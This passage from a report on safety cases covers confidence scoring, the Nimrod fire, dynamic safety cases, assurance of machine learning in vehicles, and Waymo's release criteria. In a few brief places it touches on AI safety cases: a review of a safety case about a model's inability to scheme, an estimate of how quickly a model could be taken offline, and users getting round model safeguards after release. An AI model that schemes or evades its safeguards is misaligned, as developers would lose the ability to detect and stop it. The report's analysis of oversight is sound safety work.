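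Littlewood and Strigini then consider whether other evidence could close the gap:

- **The developer's record.** If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance of success next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes leave a 1 in 12 chance of failure.
- **Several versions of the program.** Different teams can write versions that check each other, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.
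- **Mathematical proof.** A proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

Combining these with testing improves confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed. Years of use in many copies have shown that some software products are very reliable. But when a developer claims such reliability for a new system, most of the confidence must come from what people believed before they tested it, so a reviewer should ask what supports those beliefs.

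### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging safety cases, builds on the CAE notation and gives reviewers a way to examine those beliefs. Engineers first check that the argument is logically sound, then look for reasons it might be wrong, and only then consider probabilities.

Under Assurance 2.0, the engineers also have to state the grounds for each inference. Suppose the tank's test records show that the shut-off worked in 20 tests, and the engineers want to conclude that it will work in service. These are separate claims, connected by a *theory* that documents why this kind of evidence supports this kind of conclusion. A *sideclaim* states the conditions under which the inference holds, such as that the tests covered every temperature and flow rate that will occur at the depot. When an argument is divided by hazard, as the tank's is, the completeness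 of the hazard list (Claim 2) is a sideclaim.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types, shown here with examples for the tank.

| Type | What it puts in doubt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Petrol ran over the rim during last week's delivery |
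| Undermining | The evidence | The technician copied last year's test results |
| Undercutting | The inference from evidence to claim | Every test took place in summer |

The engineers must resolve each defeater, by changing the system or the argument, or accept it as a *residual doubt*. To accept it, they must show that the risk is small even if they have misjudged it. Bloomfield and Rushby also want them to count minor doubts, because ten unresolved warnings from a software checker might be acceptable where 100 would not be.

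The aim is an "indefeasible" case, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. This is a demanding standard, and a case that misses a hazard would fail it. People who built a system are badly placed to judge that nothing is missing, so Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders also search for defeaters.

The engineers weigh a piece of evidence by comparing how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose the claim is that the tank's new switch works in frost, and that a bad switch would stick in half of all freezing tests. Five clean tests in summer are equally likely with a good or bad switch, so they are not evidence for or against the claim. Five clean tests in frost are almost certain with a good switch but have only a 1 in 32 chance with a bad one, so they are strong evidence for the claim.

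An invented example from Bloomfield and Rushby shows why this differs from asking how probable the claim is. Correct software passes a set of tests 98.5% of the time, but incorrect software also passes 33% of the time, partly because the procedure for judging the results is poor. A pass raises the probability that the software is correct only from 98.5% to 99.5%. Making sure the specification is easy to test cuts the pass rate for incorrect software to 13%, so a pass becomes much better evidence.

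### Putting one number on confidence

Many researchers have tried to calculate a single confidence score for a whole argument. At NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 such methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five of the methods use Bayesian networks, which model how the probability of one statement depends on others. Six use theories of evidence that distinguish disbelief from ignorance, and one uses weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the inventors' own examples where they could, then changed the details to see whether the scores still made sense. Nine methods gave implausible results. The other three could not be tested this way because they had no suitable example to alter.

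Graydon and Holloway found that good evidence could hide missing or contrary evidence in six methods, those of Ayoub, Denney, Duan, Yamamoto, Zeng, and Cyra and Górski (most with co-authors). They tested Ayoub's method on an argument about 21 hazards. When the evidence about one hazard changed from good to strongly negative, the overall score fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. They then merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and the score fell to 0.08. Three methods were this sensitive to how analysts divide up hazards.

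Three more methods had faults of their own:

- Zhao's method started with 85% confidence that the hazard list was complete and 89% confidence that the system was safe. Cutting confidence in the list to 0.1% lowered confidence in safety only to 86%.
- Nair's method could give top marks to a hazard log that one incompetent engineer had compiled and another had checked, provided that they worked independently and had attended the workshops.
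- A method from a project called SERENE assessed the frequency and severity of failures separately. It gave identical results for two systems whose risks differed by a factor of 100,000.

The first of these faults is the most serious for the link between risk assessment and safety case, because the score hardly changes when nobody trusts the hazard log. A counterexample doesn't show how often a method goes wrong in practice, but Graydon and Holloway put the burden of proof on the methods' inventors. The best evidence they found was an experiment with 31 students and a survey of 21 safety experts. They saw no justification for using any of the methods to decide whether a critical system should operate.

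Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these failures come from scoring arguments before checking that they are sound. Under Assurance 2.0, strongly negative evidence about a hazard would stop the assessment before anyone calculated a score. They also multiply confidence in the claims about listed hazards by confidence in the sideclaim about the list itself, so doubt about the list lowers the overall figure proportionally. If confidence in the hazard claims is 90%, then 85% confidence in the list gives 76.5% overall, and 0.1% gives 0.09%.

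They have also stopped recommending their own earlier formulas for general use, because those gave low scores to any large argument. The new formula depends on how the supporting claims relate to each other. Three claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 can give very different totals:

| Relationship between the claims | Combined confidence |
|---|---|
| Each independently supports the same conclusion | 0.997 |
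| Each covers an equal, separate part of the problem | 0.85 |
| All must be true, and they are independent | 0.61 |
| All must be true, and nothing is known about how they are linked | 0.55 or more |

The analyst's choice of row therefore matters more than modest errors in the inputs. For an argument divided by hazard, Bloomfield and Rushby average the confidence in the claims, weighting each by its hazard's share of the risk. This is hard to accept, because the tank faces all its hazards at once and is acceptably safe only if every claim about them is true. With 20 independent claims at 95% confidence each, the average is 95%, but the chance that all 20 are true is 36%. The average may fairly measure how much doubt the engineers have removed, but they can't use 1 minus the average as x in the conservative bound.

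The reply addresses the counterexamples but not the lack of testing. Graydon and Holloway suggested checking whether different analysts give the same argument similar scores, and whether systems with low-scoring arguments have more accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby offer worked examples instead of such trials.

Barrett and colleagues applied the earlier formulas to part of an AI safety case arguing that a model lacks the ability to help with serious cyberattacks. The fragment had seven components, and 95% confidence in its conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each. The researchers doubt that anyone could reach that level for judgements about future events, and a full safety case would have many more components.

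One claim in the fragment was that the developer could take the model offline within a week of a new type of attack. This required detecting the attack within a day, revising the safety case within five more, and shutting the model down within another day. The estimates for these steps were 48%, 81% and 56%. Their product is 22%, and Bloomfield and Rushby later agreed that multiplying was right here because each step depends on the one before. The product shows that the claim is weak, but the separate estimates are more useful because they show that detection needs the most work.

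Barrett and colleagues propose getting such estimates from language models, using a version of the Delphi method, in which experts normally give estimates, compare their reasons and then revise their estimates. They describe this as reproducible and potentially more transparent than human judgement. Reproducibility is useful but does not make the estimates accurate, since, as Graydon and Holloway point out, a method that always reported "medium" confidence would be perfectly repeatable.

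Practitioners remain sceptical of numerical methods. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed these methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Some reviewers weigh evidence in words instead. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) did so in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* because they found the likelihoods too subjective to report as numbers.

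Bloomfield and Rushby see the scores mainly as a way to compare arguments and find weak points. If a decision depends on a probability, they advise stating that probability in the claim and arguing for it there, as the depot does with its limit on fatal fires. A reviewer can then check the failure data and tests behind the number, and ask separately what would make the argument wrong.

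## When the hazard log and the argument come apart

The tank's hazard log and safety argument match because the same engineers wrote both at about the same time. On a larger system, the two can stop matching, because several organisations may share the work over years and the equipment and its use keep changing afterwards. The best-documented case is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The fleet's safety case was about 18 months old, and its hazard log included the duct that ignited the fuel.

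### The Nimrod fire

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that three design decisions had played a crucial part. In about 1969 Hawker Siddeley fitted a cross-feed duct, which carried very hot air through a compartment beside a fuel tank. British Aerospace added an air-conditioning unit supplied by that duct in about 1979, and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989.

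The fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling, escaped through a relief valve just ahead of the compartment, ran back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped in. A leaking pipe coupling was the second most likely source. After the accident, the Ministry of Defence set up a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. Its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* points out that nothing would have broken in an overflow. The valve and the duct both worked as designed, so an FMEA, which starts from failed parts, could easily have missed this route to a fire.

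The aircraft's manufacturer, by then called BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases of the safety case. The Ministry's Nimrod project team wrote the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have exposed the fire risks and prevented the accident. He had the benefit of hindsight, but much of the missing information was available at the time.

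### Where the chain broke

The analysts logged a catastrophic fire involving the cross-feed duct as hazard H73. But they missed the relief valve, although service experience had already shown that fuel could escape from it during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage further back.

They also got basic facts about the compartment wrong, as the Military Aviation Authority sets out.

| Statement in the safety case | Condition of the aircraft |
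|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the area | The area had neither |
| The cross-feed duct is in use only while the engines start | The duct routinely ran throughout the flight, to supply the air conditioning |
| Insulation keeps the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and did not cover some parts |
| A leak from a fuel coupling is "improbable", at one in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and one a fortnight by 2006 |

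At one leak per million flying hours, a fleet would need to fly 30 million hours in a year to have 30 leaks, which would mean keeping more than 3,400 aircraft in the air day and night. If the analysts meant the figure to apply to each coupling separately, the gap is smaller, but the Authority still considers the figure far too optimistic. The error mattered because it affected the hazard's ranking. Army Technology reports that the project team's leader later said the explosion had been graded "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

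Mechanics and aircrew could probably have corrected most of these statements. But according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

BAE Systems then handed over unfinished work, with 40% of the hazards still "Open" and 30% "Unclassified" ("over 30%" in the Authority's manual). H73 was both, so the two percentages cannot simply be added. Many of the open entries contained only a vague recommendation for further work. The project team later had to decide what to do about the outstanding risks, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave found the basis for these decisions "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic".

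An argument based on such a log can look complete. Tim Kelly described this problem in a 2008 article that the Authority's manual summarises. A writer can easily draw a goal stating that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated, and cite the hazard log as the evidence. A reader who trusts the diagram has no reason to open the log, where the entries may show that the goal is false.

### Why the reviewers passed it

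Three organisations could have stopped the safety case. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems gave the misleading impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the task, and deliberately withheld the number of hazards still open. The Ministry's project team had given the job to a relatively junior person without enough supervision, and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports.

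Everyone also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because the fleet had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the first 20 years did not test the permanent refuelling equipment and the RAF had begun to use the ageing aircraft much more heavily in the late 1990s. A more direct warning came in November 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227.

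In the review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave adds that the project team was working under severe pressure. The Ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years while it reorganised repeatedly and supported operations in Iraq and Afghanistan. A 1998 airworthiness report had warned that shrinking resources threatened the Nimrod fleet's safety, but officials dismissed the warning as "crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave thinks this pressure partly explains the individual failures but does not excuse them.

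### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave argued more broadly that military safety cases had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. The review lists 12 common faults, several of which weaken the link to the risk assessment. Writers gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft described it as designed and ignored its age. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process, not whether the conclusions were right. Finished cases went unused, and the Nimrod's was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

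Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints at the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash. One railway inspector told him that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective", and another witness said that auditors seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate.

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that having to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, even in honest, capable engineers. She wants analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

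In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander argue that some safety activities raise people's confidence much more than their knowledge of the danger. A review cannot detect a problem if it would reach the same verdict on a safe system and a dangerous one. QinetiQ's staff, for example, had not read the reports, so their approval would have been the same whatever the reports contained, and it gave the Ministry no information about the aircraft. The approval was still harmful, because the Ministry thought that someone had checked.

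### Replies to the critics

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. In 2017 he told nuclear engineers that the method was "invaluable" when people used it properly, and he blamed problems on its abuse. This defence has some merit. The Nimrod's safety case contained false facts, unranked hazards and reports that reviewers had not read, and these would have spoiled any kind of analysis, including one meant to show that the aircraft was dangerous. Engineers who check a design against fixed rules can also be too eager to pass it.

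Leveson's advice would still have helped, because a team told to find out how the Nimrod could burn would have had good reason to ask mechanics how often the fuel couplings leaked. But engineers can follow her advice without giving up the safety case, for instance by paying outsiders to search for defeaters before anyone accepts the case. In the tank example, the outside engineer's review under Claim 2 is much more useful if the engineer's job is to find a missing hazard rather than to confirm the list.

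As a remedy, Haddon-Cave recommended renaming the safety case the "risk case" to remind people that they were managing risk, not assuming safety. Each aircraft type would have one short risk case and a single risk register. The armed services and the regulator would write the risk case instead of paying industry to do so, and the people who flew and maintained the aircraft would have a major role. John McDermid and Kelly, at the University of York, similarly thought the argument should be that the risks are controlled, not that the system is safe, and that it should identify where more work is needed. Under that approach, H73 would have appeared in the argument itself as unfinished work.

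The Ministry accepted most of this but never really adopted the name. In *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued that December, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the Ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The defence secretary promised rules for "platform risk cases". By 2012 those rules had gone back to "safety cases", and the MAA External Audit Panel marked the recommendation as completed in *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*. The regulator audits the cases but does not own them, as the review had wanted. A safety case is still defined as an argument that the system is safe.

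Changing the name would probably have achieved little without the other reforms. Even with them, some of the old faults returned. The Authority admits in its manual that safety cases were "all too often" a store of evidence with no clear argument. In *System Safety Risk Management* (2019), a leaflet written after another fatal accident, the Ministry of Defence warned that some project teams were using unsuitable tools for risk assessment, which could leave risks unidentified.

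### Do safety cases make anything safer?

One disaster cannot settle this question, because it provides no evidence about accidents that other safety cases may have prevented. The wider evidence, discussed earlier, is thin. Habli and colleagues warn of a "crisis of legitimacy", partly because researchers keep proposing new methods and tools without knowing how these compare with what engineers do in practice. They want studies that establish which needs a safety case is supposed to meet, and then how and in what circumstances writing one meets them.

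Hospitals offer some of the more direct evidence, since they have only recently begun to try safety cases. Elisa Liberati and colleagues studied a British programme in which clinical teams wrote safety cases for their own services. The work helped the teams find hazards, including some that had been hidden, but it took a lot of scarce time and skill. Staff could not fix many of the problems they found, because the causes lay elsewhere in the organisation. The study did not test whether patients came to less harm.

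Sujan and colleagues (2016) reviewed how six British industries use safety cases. They suggest that hospitals should use safety cases to set out their risks, rather than to prove to a regulator that care is acceptably safe. This is close to the idea of a risk case. On this evidence, writing a safety case can make people look harder for hazards, but it is much less certain that anyone then reduces the risk.

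### Keeping the argument up to date

Unlike the Nimrod's safety case, which was wrong from the start, a sound safety case can become wrong later, when a supplier changes a part or operators find a quicker way to work. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (Kelly and McDermid, 1999) describes how to use the structure of the argument to trace the effects of such a change. An engineer first states what has changed and finds the evidence, assumption or context that it contradicts, then follows the links upwards and checks whether each claim still holds. A claim may survive the loss of one item of evidence if it has other support, so the links show only which claims might fail. The engineer then repairs the argument and repeats the check, because the repair may affect other claims.

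This method helps only if someone notices the change. Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, recommends attaching a *safety performance indicator* to each important claim. This is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold means the claim is false or at least needs review. An ordinary performance figure, such as the number of flights completed, isn't tied to a claim in this way. If the Nimrod team had attached a count of leaks to the claim that leaks were improbable, the first year of data would have contradicted the claim. Haddon-Cave criticised the fleet's managers for not monitoring trends in leaks.

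Indicators based on rare events are slow to show a change. Claim 3.1 of the tank's safety case allows petrol to reach the shut-off 0.25 times a year. Even if that rate is right, there is a 39% chance of at least one such event within two years, so a single event would not refute the claim. A count of overflows would be even less useful, because the rates claimed in the safety case imply only one in about 2,700 years. A better indicator would change earlier and count something that happens often, such as deliveries that set off the alarm.

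Denney, Pai and Habli extended this into *dynamic safety cases* in 2015. Engineers identify the doubts that matter most to the argument, monitor data about them while the system runs, analyse whether the same confidence in the claims is still justified, and respond. Software could automate some responses, for example by flagging every claim that depends on a broken assumption and assigning an engineer to review it. Their short paper proposed a direction for research and did not show that the approach prevents accidents.

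*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, by Carmen Cârlan and colleagues, adapts the idea to the most capable AI models, drawing on work on self-driving cars. The two main parts of the proposed system are automatic checks for inconsistencies between the safety case and the information behind it, and safety performance indicators that show when a claim may no longer be true. The researchers try the system on a template for arguing that a model cannot give serious help with cyberattacks, and suggest how the system's warnings could reach the people who decide whether to keep a model in use.

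Developers need to monitor safety claims after release because users can give a model new tools and find new ways around its safeguards without the developer changing anything. Useful thresholds are harder to choose, because a depot can count alarms but a developer may never learn that someone used its model in an attack. Detection was also the weakest step in the AI safety case fragment discussed earlier. Indicators cover only hazards that someone has already thought of, since a hazard missing from the log has no claim to monitor.

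### One incident, from log to revised claim

Suppose that two years after the depot completes the tank's safety case, petrol rises past the alarm level during a delivery and the shut-off closes the valve. No petrol escapes. The operator reports waiting for the alarm, which did not sound, and a technician finds that the sounder has failed. As before, all the figures are invented.

The last protection worked, but one successful closure is almost no evidence for a failure rate as low as 0.0015. The operator's account also contradicts an assumption under Claim 3.1, that operators normally stop the pump before the alarm sounds. The engineers check the alarm log and find that the alarm went off in 35 of the previous 100 deliveries. Operators have gone back to filling until it sounds.

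The engineers reopen entry TANK-01 in the hazard log. The entry already lists the habit as a contributing condition, because the STPA identified it, so they attach the incident report and record that the habit has now led to a real event. They then trace the effects through the argument. The alarm log supports Claim 3.1, which supports the limit on fatal fires in Claim 3, which supports the top claim that the tank is acceptably safe. The sudden closure also tested Claim 5, about pressure in the pipeline, but the recorded pressure stayed within the pipe's limit, so that claim stands.

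Claim 3.1 does not. The sounder develops a hidden fault 0.2 times a year. The original estimate of 0.05 relied on maintenance finding three out of four of these faults before one coincided with an inattentive operator. When operators wait for the alarm, almost every dead sounder lets petrol rise to the shut-off. Adding the 0.2 gauge failures a year gives 0.4 demands on the shut-off, and the risk becomes:

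0.4 × 0.0015 × 0.05 = 0.00003 fatal fires a year

This is one and a half times the target of 0.00002.

The engineers could tell operators to stop the pump earlier, but the habit has already returned once. Testing the shut-off every six months instead of every year would halve its chance of failure to 0.00075 and bring the risk down to 0.000015. However, 0.00075 is in the SIL 3 band, and the standard requires more rigorous development at that level, not just more frequent tests.

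They decide that operators must press a button to test the sounder before each delivery. If operators do this nine times out of ten, only a tenth of the sounder faults will remain hidden during the next delivery, or 0.02 a year. The total falls to 0.22 demands, and the risk to about 0.000017 fatal fires a year. The engineers add the test to the hazard log as a control and a safety requirement, and rewrite the claim:

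> Claim 3.1: Petrol reaches the shut-off at most 0.25 times a year, even if every operator waits for the alarm before stopping the pump.
>
> Evidence: maintenance records for the gauge (0.2 failures a year) and the sounder (0.2 hidden faults a year); delivery records showing that operators test the sounder before filling.

The limit is the same, but the claim now depends on whether operators do the test instead of on when they stop the pump. The claim would fail if operators skipped the test on more than a quarter of deliveries, so the engineers attach an indicator with a threshold of one in five. The button sounds the alarm directly and doesn't check the gauge, so the engineers leave the figure for gauge failures unchanged.

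## Machine learning in vehicles and hospitals

Engineers can compare each part of the fuel tank with a description of what it should do. If petrol reaches the high-level switch and the valve stays open, something has failed. But a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians needs a component that recognises people in camera images, and nobody can describe what a person looks like in every pose, clothing and lighting condition, so developers train a model on labelled examples instead. The trained model contains no list of rules for a reviewer to check.

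Such a car can also hit someone while every part works as intended. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator, and published a complete safety case for its pedestrian detector in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. In 25 tests with a pedestrian in the car's path, the system recognised the person in the first possible frame and braked every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two tests. In one of them, the person started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 58 km/h, and the brakes barely slowed it.

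McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that safety engineers used to concentrate on failures and assume that a system working as intended was safe. Because of autonomous machines, engineers now examine the intended function too. They have the advantage of knowing what the system is for and where people will use it.

### Searching for unknown dangers

In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions and defines the ASIL ratings described earlier. ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022, covers harm from a function that works as designed but not well enough. It includes foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks.

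Suppose analysts worry that a car's detector will miss people in dark coats at dusk. Under the process that Borg and colleagues summarise, they first judge whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they identify the conditions that trigger the problem and change the design, perhaps by adding a thermal camera or restricting the system to daylight. Testers verify the system against the known dangerous situations and validate it by searching for others, which they add to the list. The developer then estimates how likely the car is to encounter a dangerous situation that is still unknown, and releases the system only if that is unlikely enough.

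Safety cases that require the developer to search for missing hazards and estimate what remains are an advance on those that assume the hazard list is complete. But the estimate is hard to trust, because if testers find fewer new situations each month, there may be few left, or the testers may be driving the same roads in the same weather.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI components and calls for an argument that each component meets its safety requirements.

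### From a hazard to a trained model

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed method for tracing a hazard into a trained model. The method, developed at the University of York, has six stages. In each, engineers produce evidence and use it to fill in a GSN argument pattern.

| Stage | What engineers produce | Example for a pedestrian detector |
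|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Safety requirements for the component | At 50 metres from a crossing, locate people on or near it |
| Requirements | Measurable demands on the model | Detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose |
| Data | Demands on the data, then three separate datasets | Images from all times of day, taken from the car's camera position |
| Learning | The model and a log of design decisions | Reasons for choosing one network over another |
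| Verification | Results on data the developers have not seen | Performance when dirt on the lens blurs the image |
| Deployment | Tests in the whole system and a log of expected errors | Keep tracking a person whom the detector loses for a few frames |

Many mistakes can arise between the first two rows of the table. Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what they specify. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than reading it as 30, but an accuracy score counts each as one error. Engineers therefore have to decide which mistakes contribute to a hazard before they choose a performance measure.

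The data need their own requirements, because a model learns from whatever its developers collect. The AMLAS guidance cites a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men accounted for 93.6% of the training data, although doctors would use the model for women too. A written requirement for balance would have given a reviewer something to check the dataset against.

The top claim in the argument is that the component satisfies the safety requirements engineers gave it. The argument assumes those requirements are correct, and the safety case for the whole system has to support that assumption. If the system's engineers never considered people lying in the road, a detector could pass all six stages and still miss them.

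AMLAS mainly covers models that learn once from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

### What the braking system's results show

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS and ISO 21448 together, and their risk assessment found two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a person, known as "ghost braking", which can also be fatal and which the driver cannot counteract.

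Each hazard became a requirement for the detector. The detector must identify pedestrians whenever the radar indicates a collision within four seconds, and it must reject objects that do not resemble its training data. A second model is used to filter out such objects. On the verification images, the filter had the following effect.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
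| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the filter, the detector exceeded the limit on false detections. The filter corrected that but raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. As with the tank's shut-off and the pressure in the pipeline, a control for one hazard made another worse. Here the engineers could measure the trade-off and argue that both results were within their limits.

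Borg and colleagues conclude that the detector meets all its requirements, but the last row of the table casts some doubt on this. The written requirement allows two or more misses in up to 1% of sequences, while the test report uses a limit of 3%. The result was 2.3%, which meets only the test report's limit. One of the figures may be a mistake, but a reviewer would have to know which before accepting the claim.

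A more serious problem is that, across all distances, the filter increased the number of missed men from 54 to 2,600 but the number of missed women only from 74 to 87. The overall rate of 3.2% does not show this difference. The dataset contained about as many images of men as of women, so the miss rate for men was about 30 times that for women. This is hard to reconcile with a separate requirement that the detector identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance. The simulator has only a handful of human figures, so one man's outfit may be responsible.

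The engineers calculated the tank's limit of 0.002 from a tolerable frequency of fatal fires. Borg and colleagues instead took their 93% accuracy threshold from an example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked that it was feasible and worked in simulation. To derive it from a tolerable number of deaths, they would need to know how often people step in front of cars, how often drivers brake in time, and how misses in successive images are related.

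The last of these matters because misses come in clusters. Within 80 metres, the detector with its filter missed about 2% of pedestrians. If misses were independent, about 0.4% of five-frame sequences would contain two or more misses. The actual figure was six times higher. Multiplying miss rates across frames assumes independence, so it would make the detector look much safer than it is, as the same assumption did for the tank's display and alarm.

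All these results are for a clear day on an otherwise empty country road with at most one upright pedestrian. Even so, the safety case needed 34 items of evidence and documentation.

### The whole autonomous system

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to a complete vehicle, robot or medical device. It supplies the system-level requirements that AMLAS takes as given. The current version, 1.1, dates from July 2026.

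Analysts using SACE look for hazards in the system's decisions. They describe each hazardous scenario by what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and its decision. To find these scenarios, they compare the actual situation with the system's representation of it, then work out the result of each possible decision.

| What is true | What the system believes | Decision | Possible result |
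|---|---|---|---|
| An object is in a robot's path | The path is clear | Continue | Collision |
| No cyclist is on a roundabout | A cyclist is coming | Car stops | Another car hits it from behind |
| A patient's blood sugar is rising | Blood sugar is rising | Insulin pump keeps the same rate | Blood sugar reaches a dangerous level |

The insulin pump receives the right information but still selects a harmful action, so better sensors would not help. STPA would probably find the same scenarios, since it also examines a controller's model of the system it controls.

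The SACE argument includes a separate claim that the list of scenarios is complete, rather than leaving this as an assumption. The evidence for the claim is the analysis of decisions and interactions, together with a validation report. For that report, an independent expert might review the scenarios, or engineers might run simulations to look for others.

The engineers then write system-level requirements that control the scenarios and divide those requirements among the subsystems. They apply AMLAS to any component that uses machine learning. Another branch of the argument covers operation outside the intended conditions. For example, a car approved for dry roads has to detect when it is leaving those conditions and have a way to keep the risk low when it does.

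SACE does not define "sufficiently safe", so the developer has to get a definition from elsewhere. For self-driving cars, defining it is one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

### Waymo's criteria for release

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has published more than most developers about how it makes this judgement. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) explain how the company constructs its safety case, but they call their work "a methods paper, not a results paper". Outsiders cannot read the full argument and evidence.

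The top claim in Waymo's safety case is that the service poses no "unreasonable risk". Waymo's engineers divide the hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle's equipment, such as a sensor. Behavioural hazards come from how the vehicle drives, and operational hazards come from running the service, including maintenance and remote assistance. A safety case that covered only the car would leave out operational hazards.

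The 2023 paper takes its terms for linking hazards to claims from published standards. Under ISO 21448, an *acceptance criterion* defines a reasonable level of risk, and a *validation target* is a value used to argue that the system meets that criterion. The criterion might be that the cars cause fewer serious injuries per mile than human drivers, and the target might be a maximum rate of such injuries over a set number of simulated miles. UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, defines a safety case in almost the same words as the Ministry of Defence does. It defines "acceptable" by reference to the overall risk level set in the safety case, so the developer has to state and defend that level.

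*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether to release a new version of its system. The first is a hazard analysis. For each cause of a hazard, analysts estimate the probability and the worst plausible severity without safeguards, then compare the result with a risk target. If the risk exceeds the target, they assign mitigations. The criterion is satisfied only when analysts have finished every analysis in scope and engineers have implemented and verified the resulting requirements, a condition the Nimrod's safety case could not have met at its handover.

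Other criteria test the driving:

- In simulated conflicts that another road user starts, the system has to do well against a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver.
- Its predicted collision rate at each level of severity has to compare well with a human benchmark.
- It has to meet targets for obeying road rules and for not stopping where it endangers or delays others.
- Analysts assess scenarios with a high potential for injury, and track how quickly they discover new ones.

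Waymo's safety criteria belong to a "safety framework" that the company applies to each release. It uses its safety case in a slightly unusual way, to explain that framework and test whether it is valid and whether staff follow it. Waymo therefore does not need to write a new case for every software update, but a flaw in the framework could affect every release.

Favarò and colleagues do not publish the numerical targets, which they think industry and regulators should agree on. They also think nobody can yet combine risks from such different sources into one figure, so the decision rests on judging the twelve results together. An outside reviewer therefore cannot check Waymo's risk against a number, as the depot could when comparing its overflow risk with 0.00002 fires a year. Scoring by group can also hide bad results behind good ones. In the conflict tests, a scenario in which the car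 does better than the human model can offset one in the same group in which it does worse.

*Positive risk balance* is a more explicit criterion. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) expresses it as k × (system's injury rate) < (human injury rate), which must hold separately at each level of injury so that a fall in minor injuries cannot compensate for a rise in deaths. If k is 2, the system's injury rate must be less than half that of human drivers. The calculation leaves out collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent, so someone has to judge which collisions those are.

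Road data can eventually test such claims, but fatal crashes are too rare to do so quickly. Human drivers in the United States are involved in very roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the formula used earlier for clean tests, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. A major software change during that time would raise doubts about whether the earlier miles still counted. Waymo's predictions therefore combine real collisions with near misses and simulations of what might have happened. After release, the company compares the predictions with what its cars do on the road.

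### Rules for automated vehicles

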